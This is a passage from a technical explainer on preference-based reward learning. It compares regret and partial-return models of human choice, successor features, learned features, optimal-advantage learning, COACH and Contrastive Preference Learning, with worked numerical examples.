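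The third row is an easy test because the risky and safe exits are worth almost the same. More importantly, the labeller in these experiments ignores luck completely. The human study with tunnels couldn't establish that people do this, so these results show what ideal labels could achieve in games of chance.

### Results with human labels

Knox and colleagues randomly split their 1,812 human preference labels into equal parts and trained both preference models on each part separately. With ten parts or fewer (at least 181 labels each), both models always led to near-optimal driving, and the regret model usually had a slightly higher return. With 20, 50 or 100 parts, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the other model. The difference in returns was statistically significant for parts of about 91 and 36 labels (p = 0.007 and 0.003), but not for parts of about 18 (p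 = 0.076).

So the regret model needs fewer human labels than the partial return model on this map, but a few hundred are enough for either. The partial return model still depended on the added pairs with early endings. Without them, it scored −12.7 and the regret model scored 0.999.

The fitted mixture of start value, partial return and end value predicted people's choices better than regret did, but it didn't produce near-optimal driving more often than regret at any dataset size. A better description of how people choose doesn't necessarily lead to a better reward function, at least in a task this easy.

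Knox and colleagues also used 100 new maps with the same rewards to test the reward functions learned from human labels. The regret model did better for some dataset sizes and about the same for others, but none of the differences was statistically significant. This is weaker evidence than the result on the original map, which matters because a reward function is most useful when it still works after the surroundings change.

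### Why these tests say little about scale

In all these experiments, the computer had the full map and could find an optimal policy by sweeping through at most 150 cells. A robot would need a separate run of reinforcement learning for each stored policy. If a run took a million steps, the 370 or more rounds of planning for the delivery task would take at least 370 million steps. That is about a thirteenth of the five billion steps that 5,000 exact updates would need, but it is still a lot of training, and most of the runs would produce policies that the learner already had.

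The successor features would also be less accurate. Value iteration calculates them almost exactly for every cell of a grid, but for a robot, a neural network has to estimate them from experience, including for states and actions the stored policy rarely reaches. Overestimates are particularly harmful because taking the maximum over many policies tends to select them, and then $\tilde V$ and $\tilde Q$ are no longer lower bounds.

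The number of policies is another concern. Alegre and colleagues note that a complete set is often large even for simple problems, and each additional reward feature adds a dimension the stored policies must cover. The delivery game's 70 policies for six features are therefore a poor guide to how many a task with 50 features would need. Knox and colleagues also gave their learner exactly the right features, so their results don't show what happens when the person cares about something that no weighted sum of the features can express.

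## Replacing known reward features with learned ones

Algorithm 1 assumes that the person's reward for every transition is a weighted sum of features chosen before training. The learner can discover that brick is bad only if one of its features marks brick cells. If a person minds roadblocks only when the van is carrying glass, the learner needs a feature for that combination, because adding separate effects for roadblocks and glass can't represent it. In the delivery game, the six features fitted perfectly because the researchers wrote both the features and the rules.

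### One weight for every transition

Knox and colleagues describe a way to drop this assumption in a finite task. Each transition gets its own feature, which is 1 for that transition and 0 for all others. Its weight is then the reward for that transition, so the weights can represent any reward function.

On a ten-by-ten grid with four deterministic moves, this takes 400 weights. If every move could land the van in any cell, it would take 40,000. If the state were instead a black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels, there would be $2^{100}$ possible states, so four actions would need about $5 \times 10^{30}$ weights, even with deterministic moves.

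With 400 separate weights, nothing learned about one transition carries over to another. A weight changes only if its transition occurs in a segment or in one of the futures used to compute the regret gradient. Learning that one coin is good doesn't improve the reward estimates for other coins. Knox and colleagues point out that such a learner needs more preferences, and that its reward function is useless in another task with the same rules, such as a new map. The successor features also grow from 2,400 to 160,000 numbers per stored policy, and the stored policies have to cover a 400-dimensional space.

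### What a missing feature does to regret

Suppose a van can reach a customer by a two-step road that passes a school or a four-step road that doesn't. The person's reward is −1 per step and another −3 for passing the school, so the total reward is −5 for the short road and −4 for the long one. At a second junction, the roads have the same lengths but neither passes a school, so the totals are −2 and −4. All roads are one-way. The learner's only feature counts steps, and its weight $w$ should be −1.

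People compare the first step along each road. If they follow the regret model, they choose the long road 73% of the time near the school and 12% at the other junction. The learner can't distinguish between the junctions, so it assigns the long road the same probability, logistic($2w$), at both. With unlimited labels, half from each junction, its best fit is the average, 43%, which gives $w = -0.15$.

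| First step | True regret | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|
| Short road, past the school | 1 | 0 |
| Long road, avoiding the school | 0 | 0.30 |
| Short road, no school | 0 | 0 |
| Long road, no school | 2 | 0.30 |

The fitted reward penalizes each step far too little, and the van still drives past the school. More labels would only reduce the uncertainty around −0.15. Watching the clips wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the school lies beyond the end of both. Under partial return, these comparisons would have no effect on $w$, since each clip contains one step. A regret learner has to explain them by what lies outside the clips, and without the right feature it attributes them to something else.

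The mean loss is 0.682, barely better than a coin flip, whereas the true reward function would reach 0.474. In a real project, we wouldn't know the second figure, and inconsistent choices also raise the loss, so a high loss alone doesn't show that a feature is missing. Comparing predictions with people's choices in different kinds of situation is more informative. Here the model predicts 43% at both junctions, but the actual percentage is well above that at one and well below it at the other. Errors that vary by location like this suggest a missing feature.

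### Why a neural reward breaks the stored summaries

A neural network can learn its own features. The last layer of a reward network usually computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layers below:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \phi_\theta(s,a)^\top w,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the lower layers. This looks like the linear reward of Algorithm 1, but training changes $\theta$ as well as $w$, and the stored successor features are sums of the old features. Suppose one feature has the value 1 on brick and a weight of −2, and a stored policy crosses three brick cells. The stored sum is 3 and the policy's value is −6. If training raises the feature's value on brick to 1.5, the policy is really worth −9, but the stored sum still gives −6.

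A more basic problem is that the loss in Algorithm 1 contains only $w$ and the stored sums, which are constants. Its gradient with respect to $\theta$ is therefore zero, so training on the preferences can't improve the features.

The stored policies, however, remain useful when the reward changes, because each policy's value under the new reward is still a lower bound on the optimal value. The learner could store recordings of what each policy does, run them through the current network and add up the rewards. In a deterministic task the size of Knox and colleagues' human study, it would need recordings of each policy from the first and last states of 3,624 segments. With 70 policies and 100 steps per recording, each pass through the data would run about 51 million transitions through the network. That is a lot if the states are images but manageable if they are short descriptions of a robot's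 joints, and it requires no planning after the policies have been trained.

The alternative is to freeze $\theta$ and train only $w$, which works only if the reward is linear in the frozen features. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* uses ordinary choices between trajectories to fit two kinds of reward to feature vectors, a weighted sum and a network with two layers of 256 units. Successor features could handle only the weighted sum, because a sum of features doesn't determine the sum of a nonlinear function of them. For example, if the reward is the square of a feature, one cell with the value 2 gives a reward of 4, while two cells with the value 1 give a total of 2, even though the feature sums to 2 in both cases.

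### Features from self-supervised tasks

Knox and colleagues suggest learning the features through self-supervised tasks, as Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) did for Atari games in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) presents an earlier version of that method, which learns features from rankings alone. Both methods draw a large sample of reward functions that fit the preferences, instead of finding a single best one, and the spread of the sample shows how uncertain the learner is. The sampler repeatedly proposes a small change to the weights and accepts or rejects it based on how well the new weights fit the labels. Older Bayesian methods had to solve the whole task for every proposal, which takes more than ten hours for one Atari game.

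For each of five games, Brown and colleagues used 12 demonstrations from partly trained agents. They labelled all 66 pairs by the true score, which they hid from the learner. A network turned four greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels into 64 features. It trained on the rankings and on four self-supervised tasks, which need no labels because the recordings contain the answers:

- predicting which action came between two frames
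- predicting the features of later frames from the actions
- predicting how many steps separate two moments
- reconstructing the frames from the features

The researchers then froze the network and sampled only the 64 weights of a linear reward. They had already summed the features over each demonstration, so evaluating each proposal took only 12 dot products. A laptop produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes.

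To test the features, they trained new agents on the average of the sampled reward functions. The table gives the agents' mean game scores.

| Game | Best demonstration | Features from rankings only | Self-supervised only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,817 | 180 | 5,505 |
| Breakout | 32 | 390 | 360 | 391 |
| Enduro | 84 | 473 | 0 | 488 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 675 | 674 | 735 |
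| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,482 | 391 | 1,119 |

Self-supervised features alone failed to match the best demonstration in three of the five games. Evidently, features can predict how a game works without capturing what counts as playing it well. Adding the self-supervised tasks to the rankings helped a lot in Beam Rider, made little difference in three games and lowered the score in Space Invaders. The preferences therefore had a large influence on the features.

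All of this used partial return. Knox and colleagues say the algorithm has requirements similar to those of their own, but it is fast because it needs no optimal values. A regret version would first have to train a set of policies. At ten hours each, 70 policies would take about a month on one graphics card. Sampling would still take little compute. With the deterministic formula, the learner needs values only at the first and last states of the 12 demonstrations, which takes about 108,000 multiplications per proposal. The test would also need clips from the middle of games, because regret and partial return can be the same for complete games.

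Errors in the reward could do more damage under a regret model. In Seaquest, an agent that did nothing had a predicted return of 2,472 under the sampled rewards, compared with 56 for agents that played properly. If Algorithm 1 had stored the idle policy, it would have treated doing nothing as optimal and assigned every other policy a large regret. Brown and colleagues fixed the prediction by adding a single ranked clip of the idle agent, which lowered its predicted return to −322.

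### Features from a partial return network

Knox and colleagues also suggest training a neural reward under partial return, then freezing all but its last layer and fitting that layer under regret. This is simpler than inventing self-supervised tasks, and it trains the features on what people care about. Brown and Niekum had used 65 such features, though they fitted the last layer under partial return too. Their agents beat the best demonstration in four of the five games but scored only 879 in Beam Rider. In some games the sampled rewards also ranked policies poorly. Brown and Niekum suspected the features had overfitted to the rankings, which is why the later paper added self-supervised tasks.

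Regret-based preferences add a further difficulty. Knox and colleagues show in their 2023 paper that a network fitted to such preferences with the partial return formula learns the optimal advantage instead of the reward. In the school example, it would learn that the first step onto the short road is bad. A feature for that step marks a decision at one junction and doesn't identify other routes past the school, so freezing it would leave the regret learner without the feature it needs. Longer clips that include the school would help, but Knox and colleagues did not test the proposal.

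### Refreshing the policies and features together

Their suggestion to pause and train a new policy on the current reward estimate becomes more useful when the features are learned. Between pauses, the features stay frozen and the learner fits only $w$. At each pause, it can update the lower layers, train a policy on the new reward and recompute the successor features of every stored policy. The remaining error comes from keeping the features frozen for too long and from policies still missing from the stored set. A learner that paused after every update and kept only its newest policy would be using alternating updates.

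New policies can also supply new comparisons. In Breakout, Brown and colleagues added one game by an agent trained on the most probable reward function, ranked above the original demonstrations, and one by an agent that never released the ball, ranked below them. The idle agent's predicted return fell from 41 to −5. A cautious estimate of the trained agent's return, set so that 95% of the sampled reward functions give a higher value, rose from −370 to 289. This supports showing people the behavior that the current reward produces, but the features were not updated and the labels were again based on partial return. Refreshing is still only a proposal for regret models.

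### Value functions that accept any reward

Another approach is to train a network in advance to estimate optimal values for whatever reward function it receives. The universal successor features mentioned earlier do this for rewards that are weighted sums of a fixed set of features. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) describes how such a system approximates other rewards, using linear regression to find the closest weighted sum of its features.

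Forward-backward representations learn the features and the values together. They start from the successor measure, which gives the expected discounted number of visits to each future state. Multiplying the visits by the rewards and adding up gives a policy's value under any reward. *P-BFM* (2026) applies the method to humanoid robots. When the number of states is finite, its approximation of the visits to a state $s'$, after action $a$ in state $s$, comes to

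$$\text{visits}_z(s') \approx \rho(s')\,\big[B(s') \cdot F(s,a,z)\big].$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of states in the training data, $B$ summarises a state in $d$ numbers, and $F$ summarises where policy $\pi_z$ goes. The vector $z$ selects the policy and also encodes the reward:

$$z = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\big[B(s)\,\hat r(s)\big].$$

Combining the two formulas gives $Q(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^\top z$. Pretraining makes $\pi_z$ choose the action that maximizes this value, so it approximates $Q^*$ for the reward $\hat r$.

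A regret learner could freeze $F$ and $B$ and leave the reward network free to change. For each update, it would compute the current reward on a sample of, say, 10,000 states, average to get $z$, and estimate the regret of a step as

$$\max_b F(s,b,z)^\top z - F(s,a,z)^\top z.$$

This can't be negative. The gradient reaches the reward network through $z$, and if the learner treats $F$ as a constant while differentiating, the result approximates the expected sum of reward gradients given by the envelope theorem. Reward learning involves no planning.

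The weakness is that $z$ compresses the whole reward into $d$ numbers. If $B$ gives a school the same summary as an ordinary street, a penalty at the school has the same effect on $z$ as a small penalty spread over all such streets. Even if the reward network represents the school perfectly, the regret estimate can't distinguish between these two penalties. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* states the corresponding condition for successor features, which guarantee an optimal policy only if the reward is a weighted sum of the features. The value estimates therefore still assume a linear reward, even when the reward model is a neural network.

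A finite task has an exact representation when $d$ equals the number of states, but this is equivalent to using a table. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) examines when exact representations exist and proposes learning them for one fixed behaviour policy instead. For a regret learner, the fixed policy's values would be only lower bounds on the optimal values, as in Algorithm 1.

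*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) applies forward-backward representations to learning from a fixed set of preferences. Calculating regret with them would be more demanding than controlling a robot, because good control needs the best action to have the highest value, while regret also depends on the size of the gap between that value and the others. The delivery grid would be a good place to check the calculated regret, since exact regret is available there.

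### Learning the values and reading off the reward

An older idea from inverse reinforcement learning avoids planning in a different way. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation* (2017) trains a single function that combines the reward for entering a state with the value of what follows:

$$f(s) = r(s) + \gamma V^*(s).$$

The value of an action is then the expected $f$ of the next state, and $V^*(s)$ is the highest action value in $s$. The reward is $f(s) - \gamma V^*(s)$. For any $f$, the resulting reward and optimal values are consistent, so the optimal values are never out of date with the reward.

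The paper fits $f$ to demonstrations, but the regret formula could use $f$ directly. The regret of a step is the expected $f$ after the best action minus the expected $f$ after the chosen one. Only the transition model needs to be frozen. The learner has to know or estimate the outcome of every action, which is easy with four moves and harder with a robot's continuous motor commands.

The remaining problem is where the update places the reward. In the earlier example, an agent at Y can stop or go to X, where the better turn is worth 2. With a step size of 1, a person's choice of "go" raises $f(X)$ from 2 to 2.12. The turns beyond X keep their values, so the extra 0.12 becomes a reward for entering X itself. The policy is still right on this map, but the reward could mislead an agent on a map where X leads somewhere else. For a task with few actions and a good simulator, this method still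 looks like the easiest way to try a neural reward under regret.

### The gap in recent work

No published work up to late 2026 appears to fit an explicit neural reward function under the regret model. The literature is large, so one may exist, but the closest recent papers each change either the preference model or what is learned.

Saxena and colleagues, whose method uses partial return, trained their neural reward on labels from a scripted teacher that picked the segment with the larger true return. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) also fits its neural reward without regret. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) accepts the case for regret but finds that it takes too much computation in continuous tasks, even for generating artificial labels from a known reward. It compares whole trajectories instead of segments, although this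 makes it harder to work out how much each step contributed. The need for this computation also makes a neural regret learner hard to evaluate, since a proper test needs labels that follow regret.

Papers that adopt the regret model tend not to learn an explicit reward. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* considers treating a learned advantage as a reward, but instead learns a policy directly. *PAWS* (2026) trains a neural network on regret-based comparisons, but the network outputs an advantage for each state and action rather than a reward.

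## Learning the optimal advantage instead of a reward

A regret learner has to plan because it explains people's choices through a reward function, and rewards determine advantages only by way of optimal behaviour. In their 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues skip the reward and fit the advantages directly. They point out that both preference models have the same form,

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\Big(\sum_{\sigma_1} g(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{\sigma_2} g(s_t,a_t)\Big),$$

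where $g$ assigns a number to each step. If people choose by partial return, $g$ is the reward. If they choose by regret, $g$ is the optimal advantage $A^*$. Reward-learning software such as Christiano and colleagues' looks for the $g$ that makes the recorded choices most probable, and it works the same way whatever $g$ represents. So if people choose by regret, software written to learn a reward actually learns an estimate of the optimal advantage, $\hat A^*$.

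The gradient of the loss then involves only the steps inside the two segments. Training requires no planning, and $g$ can be any neural network. On the grid where every step has a reward of −1, the learner would assign about −2 to each step away from the goal and 0 to each step towards it. It would not need to work out any routes, because the people who compared the segments have already taken the rest of the route into account.

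After learning $g$, the agent doesn't need any reinforcement learning. In each state, it takes the action with the highest $g$. With four possible moves, this means comparing four numbers. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that finding the highest $g$ can be difficult when there are very many actions, and a robot's continuous motor commands raise the same problem.

The method's main drawback is that it needs a lot of data. A table of advantages, like the table with a separate reward for every transition, changes only at the steps that people compared, and what it learns at one step doesn't carry over to others. A neural network can generalise to states that look similar, but the best action may differ between them, as it did at the two junctions in the school example.

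### Treating exact advantages as rewards

In most projects that learn $g$ from preferences, researchers assume it is a reward and train an agent to maximise its sum. If people choose by regret, this assumption is wrong, but Knox and colleagues prove that it does no harm when $g$ equals $A^*$ exactly.

Optimal advantages are never above 0, so if they are the rewards, no policy can collect more than 0, and a policy that always takes a best action collects exactly 0. The optimal value of every state is therefore 0, and the value of an action is

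$$Q(s,a) = A^*(s,a) + \gamma \cdot 0 = A^*(s,a).$$

The best actions under the new reward are those with the highest $A^*$, which were also the best under the original reward, so the set of optimal policies stays the same.

The discount factor used in training multiplies a zero, so it has no effect on the optimal policies. The person's own discount factor still matters because it is part of $A^*$. In the earlier example, one action gave a reward of 1 immediately and the other led to a reward of 2 one step later. The advantages of these actions are −0.8 and 0 for a person with $\gamma = 0.9$, and 0 and −0.2 for a person with $\gamma = 0.4$. An agent trained on either person's advantages will pick the action that person thinks is best, whatever discount factor the engineers choose.

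Using $A^*$ as a reward is also a strong form of reward shaping, which means changing a reward to make learning easier. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ does not change the optimal policies, for any function $\Phi$ of the state. They recommended $\Phi = V^*$, which makes the shaped reward $r + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$. The average of this reward over the possible next states is $A^*(s,a)$. An agent that receives $A^*$ as its reward finds out immediately whether an action was good, instead of having to trace a later success back to it.

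Knox and colleagues tested this in 100 random grid worlds, with 100,000 artificial preferences that followed regret without noise. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the values of actions by trial and error, learned faster from $\hat A^*$ than from the true reward. Acting greedily on $\hat A^*$ did even better because it needed no trial and error. These results may help explain why the partial return model has worked well in practice even though it predicts people's choices less accurately.

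### A loop that never ends

An estimate of $A^*$ can be wrong without changing which actions are greedy. As with rewards, adding a constant to every value of $g$ doesn't change the predictions for segments of equal length, so the labels can't ensure that the highest value in each state is 0, as it is for the true $A^*$.

Suppose a van drives on a one-way ring road with junctions 1, 2 and 3. At junction 3 it can leave the ring, which ends the episode, or drive on to junction 1. Every move has a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. Returning to junction 1 means four more moves instead of one, so its advantage is −3. Now suppose that the learned values are all 1.2 too high:

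| Move | True reward | $A^*$ | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | −1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 2 to 3 | −1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Leave at 3 | −1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 3 to 1 | −1 | −3 | −1.8 |

At junction 3, a greedy agent leaves because leaving has a value of 1.2 and staying on the ring has a value of −1.8. But if the learned values are treated as rewards, one lap of the ring gives a total reward of $1.2 + 1.2 - 1.8 = 0.6$. Starting from junction 1, the van gets 3.6 if it leaves at the first opportunity and another 0.6 for every extra lap, so the best policy is to circle forever. Any constant error above 1 makes circling forever the best policy.

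The discount factor matters again. With $\gamma = 0.9$, circling forever from junction 3 is worth 0.93, less than the 1.2 for leaving, so the van leaves. With $\gamma = 0.99$, circling is worth about 19, so the van keeps circling.

Errors in the other direction are a problem in tasks where the agent should continue indefinitely. If every loop has a negative total, an agent without discounting will try to end the episode, even by harmful means.

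### Fixing the level of the estimates

Segments that end early help here too, as they do with partial return. Knox and colleagues pad them with steps in an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and where every step has a value of 0. For example, one segment might leave the ring at junction 3 and then have two padding steps, while another drives from 1 to 2 to 3 and then leaves. Both are optimal, so a person following regret would choose each half the time. With the error of 1.2, the learned values add up to 1.2 for the first segment and 3.6 for the second, which gives the second a 0.92 probability of being chosen. The learner can match the labels only by removing the error.

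The researchers tried this in 30 random grid worlds, learning a separate value for each state and action. Each segment had a random start and three random moves. They kept segments that ended early in one condition and replaced them in the other. When they used $\hat A^*$ as a reward, including the early endings significantly improved performance at every dataset size except the smallest, 300 preferences. Including them did not noticeably affect greedy action. (A caption in the published paper reverses these results, but the main text and the reasoning indicate that the caption swaps the two names.) The padding moved the highest value in each state closer to 0, but not exactly to 0.

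Another experiment tested whether loops explain the remaining differences between greedy action and training on $\hat A^*$ as a reward. It used 90 tiny grids, some where the best policy ends the episode and others where it continues forever. Knox and colleagues varied the number of preferences (10, 100 or 1,000), the segment length (one or two steps) and whether the labels had noise, giving 1,080 runs. The two methods performed differently in only 75 of them. In 73 of those, the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which method would do better, and in the other two both methods were near-optimal. This was probably not an independent test, because the hypothesis came from studying 90 small grids, apparently the same ones. But the reasoning is simple, and the ring road shows the same mechanism.

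Nobody has worked out what determines whether a learned function will contain a positive loop. Knox and colleagues warn that, even with padding, the estimates often have an arbitrary bias towards ending or continuing the episode.

Human preferences could add a bias that padding can't remove. In the delivery study, people gave the start state's value only about half the weight that regret requires. If they judged single steps with the same fitted weights of −0.53, 1 and 0.94, moving from a cell with an optimal value of 40 to one worth 41 would score about 16, and moving back about 15. If these scores were used as rewards, it would be worthwhile to drive back and forth near the destination forever. A greedy van would still drive towards the destination, because the extra credit for being in a good location applies to every action there.

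### When to keep the reinforcement learning step

If people choose by regret, acting greedily on $\hat A^*$ is simpler and safer than training on it as a reward. But if they choose by partial return, $g$ is a reward, and acting greedily on it ignores everything after the next step. On the grid where each step has a reward of −1, every action would have the same $g$, so a greedy agent would have no basis for choosing among them.

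Reinforcement learning on $g$ can work in both cases, as long as the level of the estimates is about right. Knox and colleagues consider this a benefit of the usual procedure for anyone unsure how people choose. For the same reason, they advise against correcting the level in the most direct way, by subtracting the highest value in each state. In their 90 small grids, this correction removed all differences between the two methods. But if $g$ is a reward, the subtraction can change the optimal policies. On the grid with −1 per step, it would make every reward 0, so the agent would gain nothing by reaching the goal.

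A project could compare the two methods in a simulator before choosing one. If the greedy agent finishes its tasks and the trained agent loops, the level of $g$ is probably wrong. If the greedy agent pursues only immediate rewards and the trained agent plans ahead, people may be choosing by partial return.

### What is lost without a reward function

An advantage describes a decision in a particular environment, so it can become wrong when the environment changes. In the earlier example of a depot with two roads, every cell has a reward of −1, and the customer is three steps away by the brick road and four by the plain road. The first step onto the plain road has an advantage of −1, and every other step along either road has an advantage of 0. If a diversion then sends vans from the end of the brick road back to the depot, a van that greedily follows the old advantages will circle forever.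 Retraining with the old advantages as rewards doesn't help, because a lap has a total reward of 0 and the plain road has a total of −1. With the original reward function, each lap has a total reward of −3, so a planner would find the plain road.

The step into the diversion causes the failure, because its advantage is still based on the van reaching the customer. Retraining would work if the end of the brick road were blocked instead and vans could turn round. Each step back has an advantage of −2, so the plain road would be the best choice. The greedy van would still fail, driving up to the barrier and back again.

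*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the general problem that shaped rewards can speed up learning in the original environment but may stop producing optimal behaviour when the dynamics change. Knox and colleagues also give better generalisation to new dynamics as a reason to learn a reward function.

Fitting a reward under the regret model doesn't guarantee that the reward will transfer. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies which changes to a reward leave the data the same. Shaping is one such change for regret-based preferences, because it lowers $Q^*(s,a)$ and $V^*(s)$ by the same amount. The labels are therefore equally consistent with the original reward and with $A^*$ itself, and a flexible reward network could fit them perfectly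 by learning $A^*$.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a stronger result for inferring rewards from behaviour. Every reward function has alternatives that are indistinguishable from it in the training environment but can take any value wherever the transitions later change. The same applies to regret-based preferences, since $A^*$ depends on the reward only through its average over the next states. A reward that is a weighted sum of features such as brick and coins can transfer because those features have the same meaning on a new map. Learning $A^*$ instead of a reward therefore loses much less when the reward would have been an unrestricted neural network than when it would have been a weighted sum of such features.

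Advantages are also harder to inspect. A reward of −2 for brick represents how the person values brick, and an engineer can check it or change it and plan again. An advantage of −1 for the first step onto the plain road could mean that the road is too long, that it passes a school or that the other road has coins on it, so the engineer can't tell from the advantage alone which part of the reward to change.

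A fitted $g$ may also not be the optimal advantage of any reward. Hejna and colleagues call an advantage function consistent if it is the optimal advantage of some reward function, and they consider it difficult to learn one directly. Without entropy regularisation, consistency only requires that the highest value in every state be 0. Any $g$ that meets this condition is its own optimal advantage when used as a reward, by the same argument as before. With few actions, subtracting the highest value in each state makes $g$ consistent and leaves the greedy policy unchanged. With continuous actions, finding that value requires a search in every state. Hejna and colleagues avoid the search by fitting a policy instead of $g$, since a policy's probabilities already add up to 1. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) does the same.

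### Praise and criticism as advantages

In all these methods, people compare segments and the learner infers the advantages. A trainer who praises or criticises single actions comes closer to reporting an advantage directly. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) argue in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that such feedback measures the advantage under the learner's current policy, $A^\pi$, rather than the optimal policy.

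An action's advantage under the learner's current policy can differ from its optimal advantage while the learner is improving. Suppose a dog can take three actions, worth 0, 1 and 2. If the dog nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about +1 and deserves praise. Once the dog nearly always takes the best action, the middle one has an advantage of about −1 and deserves criticism. The optimal advantage of the middle action is −1 throughout.

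To test this, the researchers asked workers on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden cells. People rated every step on a scale from −50 to 50. In the last of three rounds, every dog took a route that avoided the forbidden cells but was too long. The earlier two rounds had shown either worse behaviour, the same behaviour or the best behaviour. The table gives the average rating of the first step in the last round:

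| Earlier behaviour | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Worse | 9.8 |
| The same | −18.3 |
| Better | −10.8 |

People rated the same step positively only when it was an improvement, so their feedback depends on what the learner did before. But it doesn't match $A^\pi$ very well. Under $A^\pi$, a dog that repeats its usual behaviour should get a rating of about 0, and a dog that gets worse should get the lowest rating. People rated both negatively, which looks more like the optimal advantage, with extra credit for dogs that improved.

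MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH, uses the feedback $f$ to adjust the policy directly:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $\alpha$ for the learning rate. Praise makes an action more likely and criticism makes it less likely. If the feedback equals $A^\pi$, the policy converges to a local optimum, without a reward function or a separate estimate of values.

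The researchers compared COACH with Q-learning and with TAMER, an earlier method by Knox and Peter Stone that predicts the trainer's feedback and chooses the action with the highest prediction. When a simulated trainer gave +1 for every correct action, TAMER and COACH both did well, but Q-learning ran into the loop problem again and kept collecting positive feedback instead of finishing the task. When the feedback was $A^\pi$, COACH did best, and TAMER failed to improve in 29% of the trials. The researchers also used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours in under two minutes each, though one of them was the trainer.

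*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) showed that COACH can learn poor policies when trainers give rewards or mark actions as right or wrong, because it ignores the discount factor. The paper added the discount to the update and proved that the new version converges for all three kinds of feedback it considered. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH with a neural network that learns from raw Minecraft images. One agent learned to walk to a gold block, and another to patrol the edge of a room, in 10 to 15 minutes with fewer than 100 pieces of feedback. However, the network had already learned to compress images from 10,000 examples, and both trainers had co-written the paper.

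Feedback of this kind is hard to store and reuse, because an action that earned praise earlier may deserve criticism once the policy changes. Arumugam and colleagues reuse recent feedback and correct for changes in how often the policy takes each action, but the praise or criticism still refers to the old policy. Preferences that follow regret don't go out of date like this, because the optimal advantage doesn't depend on the learner's current policy.

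## Learning a policy directly from regret-based preferences

Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), which Hejna and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits a policy rather than an advantage function to the preferences. It needs no reward function, value function or planning.

### From advantages to action probabilities

CPL relies on entropy regularisation, the bonus for spreading choices that earlier smoothed the switch between policies. Researchers call reinforcement learning with this bonus maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. The bonus for an action is $-\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$, where $\alpha$ is the temperature. The best policy's probabilities are proportional to $\exp(Q^*(s,a)/\alpha)$, and by the earlier formula for the optimal value, these exponentials add up to $\exp(V^*(s)/\alpha)$. Dividing by the sum gives

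$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q^*(s,a)/\alpha)}{\exp(V^*(s)/\alpha)} = \exp(A^*(s,a)/\alpha),$$

and taking logarithms gives

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s).$$

The regret of a step is therefore $-\alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$. With $\alpha = 1$, an action the optimal policy takes 90% of the time has a regret of 0.11, and one it takes 10% of the time has a regret of 2.30.

Putting this into the regret model removes every value and reward from the formula:

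$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\Big(\sum_{\sigma_1} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) - \sum_{\sigma_2} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)\Big).$$

CPL replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with a neural network $\pi_\theta$ and minimises the usual cross-entropy loss. This is ordinary supervised learning, like training a classifier.

### The loss for one comparison

Suppose a person prefers the first of two segments, each two steps long, and let $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. A segment's score is the log-probability of its first action plus 0.9 times the log-probability of its second.

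| | Preferred segment: action probabilities | Score | Rejected segment: action probabilities | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5, 0.4 | −1.52 | 0.3, 0.6 | −1.66 |
| After some updates | 0.6, 0.5 | −1.13 | 0.2, 0.5 | −2.23 |

Before training, the scores differ by 0.15, so the model gives the person's choice a probability of 0.536 and the loss is 0.623. After the updates, the difference is 1.10, the probability is 0.75 and the loss is 0.288.

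The gradient is the prediction error times the gradient of the difference in scores. At the start, the error is $0.536 - 1 = -0.464$. A descent step makes the preferred segment's actions more likely and the rejected segment's actions less likely. Behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to imitate recorded actions, does only the first of these. In CPL, both effects weaken as the prediction improves.

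A low temperature $\alpha$ turns moderately consistent preferences into a nearly deterministic policy. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the model assigns the preferred segment a probability of 0.75 only if the discounted product of action probabilities is about 59,000 times larger for that segment than for the rejected one. With $\alpha = 1$, a factor of 3 is enough.

### What normalised probabilities guarantee

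Hejna and colleagues prove that the advantages implied by a CPL policy are always the optimal advantages of some reward function. The proof uses the reward $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$, where $\pi$ is the learned policy. If an agent follows another policy $\rho$, its expected reward plus entropy bonus in a state is

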